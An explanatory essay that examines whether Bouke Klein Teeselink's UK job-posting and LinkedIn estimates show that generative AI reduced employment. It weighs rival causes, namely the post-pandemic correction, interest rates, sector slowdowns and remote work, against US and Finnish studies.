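# How well Bouke Klein Teeselink's UK estimates identify the effect of AI on jobs

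## What did the UK study find, and what must be true for AI to be the cause?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. These models can draft, summarise, translate and write code, and economists soon began asking whether employers would need fewer people for office work, especially in junior roles. Employment totals alone are not enough to tell, because many things affect the number of jobs at once.

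In the working paper *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, produced an early estimate of AI's effect on jobs in the United Kingdom. He compared exposed firms and occupations, whose tasks a language model could largely do, with those where it could do little, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The exposed group fell behind. According to the university summary that Klein Teeselink (2025) shared when he announced the paper on Bluesky that October, vacancies fell in exposed industries and entry-level roles were harmed, while customer-facing jobs held up. The study observed a gap between the two groups, but attributing it to AI is an inference that depends on assumptions about what would have happened to the same firms if ChatGPT had not been released.

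### How the comparison works

The study uses millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to Vickers in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, an article in the parliamentary magazine *The House*. In *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, Serôdio, who doubts that AI explains most of the fall in entry-level work, says the employment data cover 75 million "spells", each being one person's stay in one job. Profiles that list jobs with dates let a researcher count who worked at a firm in a given month and how senior they were. Unlike payroll records, though, profiles depend on people updating them, and late or missing updates distort the count.

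Klein Teeselink explained the method in an interview, Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. It starts with the work of other researchers, who marked the tasks in each occupation that AI could do in about half the time a person now takes. The share of tasks marked is the occupation's AI exposure, a number between 0 and 1, and a table of these scores is an exposure index. An occupation can score high even if nobody in it uses AI, because the score does not measure actual use, which is called AI adoption. Whether exposure is a fair proxy for AI's effect on a job is a separate dispute.

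To score a firm, he takes everyone who works there and averages the scores of their occupations:

$$E_f = \sum_o s_{fo}\, e_o$$

Here $e_o$ is the exposure score of occupation $o$, $s_{fo}$ is the share of firm $f$'s staff in that occupation, and $E_f$ is the firm's exposure.

Two invented firms, Ledger and Ridge, each start with 100 staff, whose jobs have invented exposure scores. Ledger employs 75 accountants (score 0.7) and 25 building managers (0.3), so its exposure is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. Ridge employs 80 roofers (0) and 20 clerks (0.5), so its exposure is 0.1. Eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, Ledger has 103 staff and Ridge has 105, so Ledger's growth is 2 percentage points lower. The method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. The firms' exposures differ by 0.5, so the estimate for a full unit of exposure is −2 ÷ 0.5, or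 −4 percentage points.

Ledger never shrank in this example. It hired three people and still contributes to a measured "decline", because the method only ever compares.

A regression does the same for thousands of firms at once. The textbook form that fits Klein Teeselink's description (his own version may carry more controls) is:

$$\ln Y_{ft} = \alpha_f + \lambda_t + \beta\,(E_f \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

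$Y_{ft}$ is the number of people firm $f$ employs in month $t$, and the logarithm turns changes into approximate percentages. $\alpha_f$ is a firm fixed effect, which removes everything about a firm that stays constant, such as its location or a consistently large workforce. $\lambda_t$ is a period fixed effect, which removes whatever affects all firms equally in a given month, such as the shared effect of a recession. $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and $\varepsilon_{ft}$ is whatever remains unexplained. $\beta$, the number of interest, is the change in employment after ChatGPT's release at a firm with an exposure of 1, minus the change at a firm with an exposure of 0. The occupation-level estimates use occupations in place of firms.

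A firm's exposure score has to be based on the staff it had before ChatGPT. If a researcher recalculated the score afterwards, a firm that had stopped hiring junior accountants would get a lower one, so the score would partly reflect the hiring changes it is used to explain. In the interview, Klein Teeselink mentions only that he uses all the people working in the firm, without giving a date.

### The estimates and their scale

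According to Serôdio, the main result is a 4.5% cut in total employment at maximally exposed firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Vickers reports the same figure and says almost all of the cut came from junior positions, which fell by 5.8%. Exposed firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies, so a firm with a 50% chance of advertising a job in some period would drop to about 34%. Listings for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts fell most, while listings for sales representatives and similar jobs rose slightly.

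If senior employment did not change at all, a 5.8% fall in junior posts would produce a 4.5% fall overall only if junior posts made up about 78% of the workforce (4.5 ÷ 5.8). That share is rough, because regression averages do not add up as exactly as headcounts. Still, it suggests that "junior" covers far more people here than recent graduates, so Klein Teeselink probably measured something broader than the loss of first jobs.

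The word "maximally" also needs care. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026), which cites the UK paper, reports that paper's result for junior roles as a 0.4% reduction for each standard deviation of exposure, with negligible changes in senior roles. A standard deviation measures how far firms typically lie from the average. Both 5.8% and 0.4% can be right if the larger figure compares a firm with no exposed tasks to a firm with only exposed tasks, and one standard deviation covers about 0.07 of that range. This is plausible because most firms employ a mix of staff, such as accountants and building managers, so their average exposures are close together.

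This reading is an inference from two secondary accounts. If it is right, hardly any firm loses 5.8% of its junior staff relative to an actual competitor. Junior employment would differ by 0.8% between a firm one standard deviation above the average in AI exposure and a firm one below it. The effect on total employment shrinks in proportion, to roughly 0.3% per standard deviation. An effect of that size could still matter across a national economy, but it is much smaller than a loss of one job in twenty at exposed firms.

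The results differ sharply by wage level. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the decline is "highly concentrated" in high-wage industries and occupations, and that in low-wage industries the exposed and less exposed groups continued to behave alike after ChatGPT's release. Press accounts differ slightly on the size of the decline at high-paying firms, but not by enough to affect the argument. eWeek's *Study Warns AI May Wipe Out 3M Low-Skilled UK Jobs by 2035* (2025) gives about 9.4%. *UK's 8 Million AI-Exposed Jobs*, a post on the blog Can Robots Take My Job, gives 9.6%, with close to no change at low-paying firms, and a Dailymotion video repeats the 9.6% figure.

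A bigger problem is that eWeek describes the estimate as job losses "between 2021 and 2025", which is the period the data cover. The estimate is the change in employment at more exposed firms after November 2022 relative to the change at less exposed firms. It would be the same whether employment at the more exposed firms fell or just grew more slowly.

The pay results come from weaker sources. Can Robots Take My Job reports that postings for exposed occupations fell by 23.4% and that advertised pay fell by £2,951, or 6.3%, which implies an average advertised salary of a little under £47,000. The direction agrees with Klein Teeselink's own account, in which both hiring and salaries declined. The Dailymotion video, however, reports that average pay at exposed firms rose by more than £1,300. Both can be true. If a firm hires fewer juniors, the average salary of its remaining staff rises even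 if nobody gets a raise, while the pay offered in new advertisements falls. Advertised pay is therefore the better guide to demand, because average pay mostly reflects which staff remain.

### What has to hold

$\beta$ measures the effect of AI only if more and less exposed firms would have kept moving together without ChatGPT. This is the parallel trends assumption, and in the example it means that Ledger would have grown by 5%, as Ridge did. If accountancy firms had instead hired too many people in 2021 and were heading for 3% growth with or without ChatGPT, AI's true effect would be zero, but the regression would still return −4%. The fixed effects would not remove this bias, because they account only for what is constant within a firm or common to all firms in a month, and a slowdown caused by earlier over-hiring in accountancy is neither constant nor common to all firms.

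A confounder is a cause other than AI that affects exposed and unexposed groups differently. Possible confounders in Britain after 2022 include the post-pandemic hiring correction, higher interest rates, slowdowns in particular sectors and the spread of remote work.

Nobody can observe the path that firms would have taken without ChatGPT. What a researcher can do is look at the earlier years, usually with an event study, which replaces the single before-and-after estimate with one for each period:

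$$\ln Y_{ft} = \alpha_f + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k\,(E_f \times 1\{t = k\}) + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

The term $1\{t = k\}$ equals 1 in period $k$ and 0 otherwise, where $k$ counts periods from the release of ChatGPT. The baseline is the last period before the release ($k = -1$). Each $\beta_k$ measures how much the gap between exposed and unexposed firms in period $k$ differs from the gap in the baseline period. If the two groups were following the same trend before the release, the $\beta_k$ for periods before the release should be close to zero.

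Klein Teeselink told Singh that high- and low-exposure groups "behave very similarly before ChatGPT" in the number of people employed, new openings and salaries, and that they gradually diverged after its release.

The check for differing trends before ChatGPT's release is fairly strong evidence against a steady drift that began long before it. A 4.5% gap after 18 months amounts to 0.75% a quarter. A drift of that size since January 2021 would have produced a gap of between 5% and 6% by November 2022. That is larger than the effect itself, so data precise enough to detect the effect should have revealed the drift too. The check is much weaker against a decline that began in, say, the summer of 2022, because the gap would have been only about 1% by the release and could easily pass for noise. It cannot rule out a shock that arrived with ChatGPT or after it. The period before the release is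 also short, at most 23 months, and it falls in the reopening after the pandemic, when hiring was far from normal.

Two other analyses of British vacancies are relevant here, though neither repeats his comparison. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics found vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT. This does not necessarily contradict Klein Teeselink. The parallel trends assumption concerns the gap between more and less exposed roles, so it can still hold if vacancies in less exposed roles were falling just as fast.

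More relevant evidence comes from *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, in which Egan (2026) found that new online vacancies have dropped by more than twice as much in the most exposed roles as in the least exposed since mid-2022. This matches the direction of Klein Teeselink's finding. But the count begins several months before ChatGPT's release, so the total doesn't show when the two groups began to diverge. The AI explanation would be harder to defend if the divergence began in July 2022 than if it began the following spring.

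The divergence was gradual, which makes it harder to use its timing to identify the cause. A minimum wage increase takes effect on a known day, so a break in the data on that day is evidence of its effect. ChatGPT also has a known release date, but no firm could have reorganised its work around it within weeks, so a sudden drop in December 2022 would have looked suspicious. One would expect a slow decline if AI spread slowly through firms, but also if borrowing became more expensive.

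The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Suppose that both firms in the earlier example would have grown to 104 workers without AI. Because of AI, Ledger turns down one trainee, who takes a clerk's job at Ridge, so Ledger ends at 103 and Ridge at 105. AI has reduced employment at Ledger by one and left total employment unchanged, but the gap between the firms is two. Such movement inflates the estimate, which is one reason why multiplying the 4.5% by the number of exposed workers does not give the national job loss.

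The split by wage level slightly narrows the alternative explanations, because any confounder must affect exposed firms in high-wage industries but not those in low-wage ones. This rules out a general reluctance to employ office staff, but not a downturn in finance, consulting and technology, where exposure and pay are both high.

### Checks and controls

A robustness check repeats an estimate with different data, controls or definitions to see whether the result holds. In his interview, Klein Teeselink says that the groups moved similarly before ChatGPT and mentions the split by wages. He does not mention repeating the estimate with a different exposure index, without technology firms, or with controls for industry, and neither Vickers nor Serôdio reports such a check. The paper may contain several, but his public case for a causal reading relies on the pre-ChatGPT comparison.

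In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Klein Teeselink calls "analytically very similar" to his own study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. They used a stronger control than he did, accounting for firm-level shocks, and the result held when they left out technology firms.

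Kauhanen and Rouvinen explain how the control works in their Finnish version of the American regression. They sort each firm's jobs into five bands by exposure to AI and track employment in each band every month. One set of fixed effects covers each band within each firm. Another covers each firm in each month and absorbs anything that affects all of a firm's bands equally, such as a lost client, a hiring freeze or a costly loan. This leaves a comparison between more and less exposed jobs within the same firm.

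Klein Teeselink's firm-level estimate cannot use that control. Every worker in a firm shares the same exposure score, so a separate fixed effect for each firm in each month would absorb the effect of AI along with any other shock to the firm. If Ledger loses a big client in 2023, the effect on its employment therefore stays in his firm-level estimate, whereas the American method removes it. Such shocks cancel out across thousands of firms unless exposed firms as a group were hit harder after 2022 for reasons other than AI, which is the main concern. The nearest substitute is a fixed effect for each industry in each month, which would compare Ledger only with other accountancy firms and not with Ridge.

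The British and American results agree, and Klein Teeselink calls them "super consistent". Because the two studies share the same logic, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that could fail for different reasons. Kauhanen and Rouvinen applied the American equation to records covering nearly all of Finland's private-sector workforce. They found that early-career employment in the more exposed bands had, if anything, risen relative to the least exposed band, so the method does not automatically produce declines. Either something about the Finnish labour market muted the effect, as they suggest, or whatever caused the decline elsewhere, whether AI or something else, was weaker in Finland.

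Klein Teeselink has since repeated the before-and-after comparison on a far larger scale, analysing hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries with Daniel Carey of the AI Objectives Institute. They found that postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). A purely British cause, such as a change in UK employment taxes, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But inflation, rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affected many countries, so they remain possible explanations.

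Even if every assumption holds and AI did open the gap, it would still be unclear how. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the result "could all just reflect uncertainty": firms that do not know whether they will need people in a few years may hold off hiring now, without having automated anything. In his view, the study does not decisively show either automation or augmentation, meaning AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. Firms that are only waiting may start hiring again once they decide what they need, but those that have automated junior work have little reason to restore the jobs.

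## Could the post-pandemic correction, interest rates or sector slowdowns explain the gap?

Every British firm faced the same rise in interest rates after 2021. The period fixed effects absorb any shock that slows growth equally at exposed and unexposed firms, so a shock distorts the estimate only if it affects exposed firms more or less than the others. To attribute the gap to the general weakness in British hiring after 2022, a critic has to show that hiring would have weakened more at accountancy firms than at roofing firms even without ChatGPT.

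### How a nationwide shock biases the estimate

Suppose a firm's growth depends on its AI exposure and also on its sensitivity to interest rates:

$$g_f = a + \beta E_f + \gamma R_f + u_f$$

Here $g_f$ is the percentage change in employment at firm $f$ from before ChatGPT's release to after it, and $a$ is the part common to all firms. $\beta$ is the effect of AI, $R_f$ is the firm's sensitivity to interest rates, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the rate rise on a firm with a sensitivity of 1. Everything else is in $u_f$, assumed here to be unrelated to exposure. A researcher who leaves out $R_f$ gets $b$ instead of $\beta$:

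$$b = \beta + \gamma\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(E_f, R_f)}{\operatorname{Var}(E_f)}$$

This is the omitted-variable formula, where $\delta$ is the difference in rate sensitivity associated with a one-unit difference in exposure. If sensitivity is unrelated to exposure, $\delta$ is zero and the estimate is right, however severe the shock.

As a hypothetical example, if interest rates alone cut employment by 3% more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, then $\gamma\delta$ is −3, and an estimate of −4.5% leaves −1.5% for AI. If rates instead cut employment by 1% more at the *least* exposed firms, the true effect of AI would be −5.5%. Biases from several omitted causes add together, so three modest ones could account for the whole estimate or cancel each other out.

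A small confounder could explain the entire estimated effect. If the main estimate shrinks to roughly 0.3% per standard deviation of exposure, as the reported figures suggest, another cause would only need to reduce firms' staff by an extra 0.3% per standard deviation.

Firm fixed effects don't help rule out the post-pandemic correction, interest rates or sector slowdowns as explanations for the gap. Industry-by-period effects and comparisons between jobs within a firm do help, but neither rules them out completely.

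| Rival cause | Industry-by-period effects | Within-firm comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the 2021–22 hiring boom | Remove over-hiring shared by an industry, but not differences between its firms | Removes a firm's general over-hiring, but not over-hiring in particular jobs |
| Rise in Bank Rate | Remove differences between industries, but not between indebted and cash-rich firms in one industry | Removes a firm's overall cutback, but not its choice of which jobs to cut |
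| Sector slowdown | Remove it if the industries are narrow enough | Removes it unless the slowdown hits some jobs harder than others |

Klein Teeselink's paper may also compare more and less exposed work within firms, in addition to its firm-level estimate. The evidence is a comment on a website of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, by a reader who claims to have helped with the paper. The commenter writes that it uses a "triple difference" estimator and finds lower hiring in more exposed work even with the firm held constant. The commenter concludes that interest rates can be ruled out as an explanation for the UK, because they affect firms and not individuals.

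Comparing jobs within the same firm does not fully rule out interest rates as an explanation. Suppose Ledger, the invented accountancy firm, has to save money when the interest rate on its loan rises. It stops recruiting trainee accountants but keeps its building managers, because the buildings still need looking after. Interest rates caused the cut, but it fell on the jobs more exposed to AI, so it would also appear in a within-firm comparison. A within-firm result would still be the best evidence available against the simpler explanation that exposed firms happened to borrow more.

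### The hiring boom and its reversal

The official count of UK job vacancies rose from about 600,000 in early 2021 to a record of about 1.3 million in spring 2022, and was already falling when ChatGPT came out. The UK study's pre-ChatGPT period therefore covers only the rebound and the first months of the decline.

Klein Teeselink reports that the two groups moved together before ChatGPT, which is some evidence against over-hiring by exposed firms in 2021 and 2022. If they had over-hired relative to other firms, they would have grown faster, and the event study should have picked that up. But two groups can grow at the same pace for different reasons. Pubs and building firms were re-hiring after lockdowns, while software firms and consultancies were expanding because of low interest rates and strong demand for digital services. Those two booms could have ended at different speeds. Data from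 2021 also can't reveal over-hiring that happened in 2020.

The American evidence is better on this point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August 2026, with payroll data up to June 2026 and a sample of firms going back to 2018. Their main estimate is now that the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

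The longer sample shows that there was a relative boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, returning the gap to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A correction should have stopped at around the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years after reaching it.

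That is a good argument against the correction as the main cause in the United States. It can't be applied to Britain in the same way because it needs data from before 2021, which Klein Teeselink's series doesn't include. He considers the two studies highly consistent, but the American groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, and he reports that the British ones were not. The furlough scheme, which kept many shop and restaurant staff on British payrolls until September 2021, may have made the swing smaller in the UK. LinkedIn profiles usually list earlier jobs, so it should be possible to check this by extending his series back to 2018.

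### The rise in Bank Rate

The Bank of England began raising Bank Rate, its main interest rate, from 0.1% in December 2021. It had reached 3% by the time of ChatGPT's release and peaked at 5.25% in August 2023. Rate rises take months, and often more than a year, to affect hiring, so much of their effect would have come in 2023, at the same time as any early effect of AI.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) draws on a December 2025 version of Klein Teeselink's paper. It reports that postings fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of AI exposure, and that the effect became statistically significant in mid-2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. It lists sensitivity to interest rates, business cycles and sector-specific shocks among the reasons results like his do not establish that AI was the cause.

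According to the same summary, postings returned to their original levels after around 20 months. If this means that the gap closed, it closed around July 2024, which neither interest rates nor AI explains well, because Bank Rate was still at its peak and AI models were getting better.

The most developed case for interest rates concerns the US. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make it in *Looking for the Ladder*, in response to the Stanford paper, and do not mention the British one. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products and so has an interest in the answer. They found that US job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

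Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates would affect exposed jobs more than others because more of them are in the industries most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that postings for exposed jobs fell further than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

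The 2020 comparison is weaker than it looks. In the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, hiring and employment both fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic, the opposite of the pattern in job postings. The pandemic recession is also a poor guide to how exposed jobs behave in a normal recession, because it shut restaurants while office staff worked from home.

Iscenko and Curto Millet have a stronger argument about how quickly firms could have adopted AI. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's programming interface, which companies need to build the model into their own systems, in March 2023, and launched its business version that August. Yet almost half of the employment decline among young American software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. It's hard to believe that firms had reorganised their work by then. Timing is also a problem for their own theory, since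 the first rate rise would have had to cut postings almost at once. Firms may have acted early because they expected higher rates, just as Klein Teeselink suggests that firms may have held off hiring because they expected AI.

Another of their points applies to the UK with one change. If a profession has equal numbers of staff at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone, its 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, because one year's intake ages out and nobody replaces it, while the older groups stay the same size. Klein Teeselink counts junior positions, not young people, but promotion moves staff out of junior positions just as ageing moves them out of the 22–25 group. A hiring freeze at exposed firms would therefore cut junior numbers and leave senior ones roughly unchanged whatever its cause, so the concentration of losses in junior roles is not evidence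 for AI in particular.

Serôdio, who discusses the UK study by name, doubts the AI explanation but also rejects the interest-rate one. He calls a weaker economy and higher rates "red herrings" and asks why they would hurt exposed occupations more than others. One answer is that exposed occupations cluster in finance and technology. But higher rates also hurt housebuilding, where a language model can do few of the tasks, so they could bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction.

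Some American evidence suggests that occupations more exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates on average. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, their reply to the interest-rate argument, using estimates of each occupation's rate sensitivity from the economists Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner. Construction is the typical sensitive, unexposed case. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same three economists in support of the opposite view, pointing to their finding that rate shocks fall hardest on workers whose tasks are easily automated. Both findings can be right, because automation before 2020 mostly affected routine work rather than writing or analysis.

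In the August revision, controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, which is 17.9 percentage points without the control and 17.8 with it. But the control could be removing only part of the effect of interest rates. The sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, so they may miss what happened to software firms in 2022.

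A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the American gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after US rates had peaked. The UK data stop in 2025, and if the British posting gap did close in 2024, the same argument can't be made for the UK.

In the February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede a point that matters more for Britain than the dispute over rate sensitivity. Once they controlled for all shocks that hit a firm as a whole, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier part at least partly to causes other than AI. Klein Teeselink's 4.5% estimate is for May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If Britain followed the American pattern, most of the period behind that estimate falls before 2024, when the American data first allow AI to be separated from other shocks. Klein Teeselink finds postings diverging by mid-2023,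 which puts the British effect earlier than the American one.

The within-firm estimate has since become less certain. The August revision describes it only as pointing in the same direction, with precision that varies between samples, and reports that it was sensitive to how the team processed the data. The 16% decline in the earlier version was a within-firm estimate, whereas the 19% decline that replaced it comes from a comparison with no controls.

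### Slowdowns in technology, finance and professional services

UK digital-sector employment fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to the UK government, and the number of 16- to 24-year-olds in computer programming dropped by 44% in one year. Small survey samples probably explain part of such a steep fall in one narrow group, and the government does not attribute it to AI. There is less sign of a slump elsewhere in the exposed part of the economy. Serôdio reports that software engineering, finance and professional services still have the strongest growth in jobs and pay.

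Slowdowns in sectors with low AI exposure push the estimate the other way, because they narrow the gap between exposed and unexposed firms. Hospitality, one of these sectors, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Those losses could have hidden part of an AI effect in the last year of the UK data.

A slump in technology does not explain the gap in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got almost the same estimate when they excluded computer occupations, and a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. They also compared exposed and unexposed jobs within professional, information and financial services, taken as one group. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 23% in the payroll data and by 21% in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. A slowdown that affected all jobs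 in these industries equally could not have caused that difference.

The payroll data and the official survey disagree, however, about education, health and public administration. The payroll data show a small gap of 7% in these sectors, while the survey shows exposed jobs growing 25% faster. Across all industries, the survey's gap is only about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of the discrepancy. Even so, the American decline looks much more like a problem with private-sector office work than with exposed work in general.

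Evidence from job postings is just as mixed. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used the tasks described in 9.4 million American postings to score their exposure to generative AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, declined through 2023 and then partly recovered, which looks more like a business cycle than the spread of a steadily improving technology. But about 39% of the decline from late 2023 onwards came from changes in the tasks that employers listed for comparable jobs. Higher interest rates are a weak explanation for those changes, because they mainly give firms a reason to post fewer jobs.

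### Whether high pay points to AI

Klein Teeselink found that the British decline was almost entirely in high-wage firms and occupations. This could be a sign of AI, since well-paid office work involves a lot of writing, analysis and code, and a firm saves more by doing without an expensive employee.

Yet one would expect chatbots to replace people first in low-paid exposed work. Clerks and call-centre staff score high on exposure, and the Stanford team found a relative decline in employment among young customer service workers. It would take a special explanation for AI to affect British consultants but not British clerks. The rival causes require no such explanation, because technology, finance and consulting pay well and expanded quickly in 2021. On balance, the wage split fits the rival causes somewhat better than it fits AI. Adding industry-by-period effects to the estimates for the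 high-wage group would test this directly.

In the closest American check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, and the 17.9-point gap fell to 9.1 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, as the UK data do, it fell from 19.3 points to 5.9 and lost statistical significance. They suggest that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt the market for educated young workers, in which case the smaller figure is closer to the truth. They also suggest that AI may have its effect through education, since language models are good at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. They call their results descriptive, not causal, but they also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which would not be expected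 if interest rates or education explained the declines.

They have another reason to doubt that a slump in graduate work explains the whole gap. Among American occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed declined while the least exposed grew. Klein Teeselink found no such gap in Britain's low-wage occupations, the closest equivalent.

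## Do remote work and national employment figures point to another cause?

Remote work could explain why the British decline does not appear in low-wage jobs. A language model could help both a consultant and a receptionist with much of their work, but only the consultant can easily do that work from home. Serôdio, of the think tank the Centre for British Progress, cites Klein Teeselink's study and challenges the AI explanation by pointing to remote work and to official data, which show employment growing in the occupations that AI should be shrinking. Klein Teeselink appears to have published no reply to either challenge.

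### The evidence for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that studies of AI exposure, including Klein Teeselink's, may have mistaken the effects of working from home for those of AI. They do not re-run his regressions. Their own data cover 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job adverts in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

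Their AI exposure score uses the same half-the-time test as Klein Teeselink's. Their remote-work score is the share of an occupation's adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. They then put both into one regression:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta_A\,(A_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_W\,(W_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the junior share of new hires, or the share of adverts asking for at most three years' experience. The unit $i$ is either an occupation within a region or a broad occupation within a firm. $A_i$ and $W_i$ are exposure to AI and to remote work, measured in standard deviations, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 in 2017–19 and 1 in 2023–25. The fixed effects work as before. The table gives the change in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, first with only that exposure in the regression and then with both.

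| Outcome | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by occupation | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm | −1.59 | −0.45 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Low-experience adverts, by occupation | −0.63 | +0.11 | −1.04 | −1.12 |
| Low-experience adverts, by firm | −1.03 | −0.15 | −1.29 | −1.17 |

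All the remote-work effects remain statistically significant in the joint regressions, but none of the AI effects do. The estimates in the first row imply that an extra standard deviation of AI exposure comes with about 0.655 of a standard deviation of remote-work exposure. Leaving out remote work therefore adds an omitted-variable bias of 0.655 × (−1.42) = −0.93 to the AI estimate, which changes it from −0.41 to −1.34.

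Neither exposure to AI nor exposure to remote work accounts for most of the fall in junior hiring. In Lambert and Schindler's British data, average monthly hires fell by about 22% in the two most junior grades between 2017–19 and 2023–25, and rose by 15% in the grades above. The junior share of hires fell from about 64% to 54%. If each standard deviation of exposure adds around two points to that fall, even occupations well below average in exposure would have lost roughly seven points. Something reduced junior hiring in almost every occupation, and comparing exposed with unexposed jobs can't identify what it was.

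### Why working from home might hurt juniors

Firms hire juniors partly for the experienced staff they may become. In Lambert and Schindler's model, written here in simpler notation, the value of a junior to the firm is:

$$V_J = \frac{m - w + pV_S}{r + p + q}$$

$m$ is what a junior produces in a year, minus the cost of senior time supervising them, and $w$ is the junior's wage. $p$ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, $q$ is the rate at which juniors leave, $V_S$ is the value of a senior, and $r$ is the discount rate.

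Suppose a trainee at Ledger, the invented accountancy firm, produces just enough to cover their wage and supervision. With $V_S$ = £50,000, $p$ = 0.25, $r$ = 0.05 and $q$ = 0.2, the trainee is worth £25,000 to the firm. If home working lowers $p$ to 0.2 and adds £3,000 a year to supervision costs, the trainee's value falls to about £15,600. Hiring in the model is proportional to this value, so Ledger would take on 38% fewer trainees even if it used no AI.

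Independent evidence supports the mechanism. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, whom Lambert and Schindler cite, found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback, and that younger engineers gained most.

The model fits one part of the British result poorly, though. In the model, harder supervision makes senior time scarcer, so firms should hire more seniors. Klein Teeselink found that senior employment changed little and total employment fell at exposed firms. Remote work is a good explanation for a shift from juniors to seniors, but a weaker one for this fall in total employment.

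### How well the data separate remote work from AI

Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between AI exposure and remote-work exposure is 0.77. Software developers score high on both and roofers score low on both, so comparing these groups can't show which exposure matters. The estimates therefore depend on occupations where the two scores differ.

Lambert and Schindler show that the overlap inflates the variance of their estimates by a factor of at most 2.4 in the joint regressions, which is tolerable. But the combined effect can still be estimated much more precisely than the separate effects of AI and remote work. In the first row of the table, the AI estimate of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to +0.3. The two estimated effects differ by 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 0.7, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. So although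 only the remote-work effect is distinguishable from zero, the two effects are probably not distinguishable from each other.

The split between AI and remote-work effects also depends heavily on clerical jobs. When Lambert and Schindler excluded office and administrative support, the firm-level AI effect grew from −0.45 to −1.03 and became significant, while the remote-work effect shrank from −1.57 to −1.14. This could mean that AI has little effect on junior hiring, or that it reduces junior hiring in analytical work but not in clerical work. The second interpretation would also fit Klein Teeselink's split by wages.

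The estimates also depend on the choice of AI exposure index. With an alternative index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, the occupation-level effects on junior hires were −1.14 for AI and −0.90 for remote work, both significant.

The regression may overstate the effect of remote work because remote work is measured better than AI exposure. The remote-work score records what employers offered, whereas the AI score records what a model could do in principle. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute some of the worse-measured one's effect to the other. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating a world in which AI caused the whole decline and remote work none of it. With as much noise as signal in the AI score, the typical estimate was −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work. They report misattribution in only 4.8% of runs, but they counted a run as misattributed only if, among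 other conditions, the remote-work estimate was at least three times the AI estimate.

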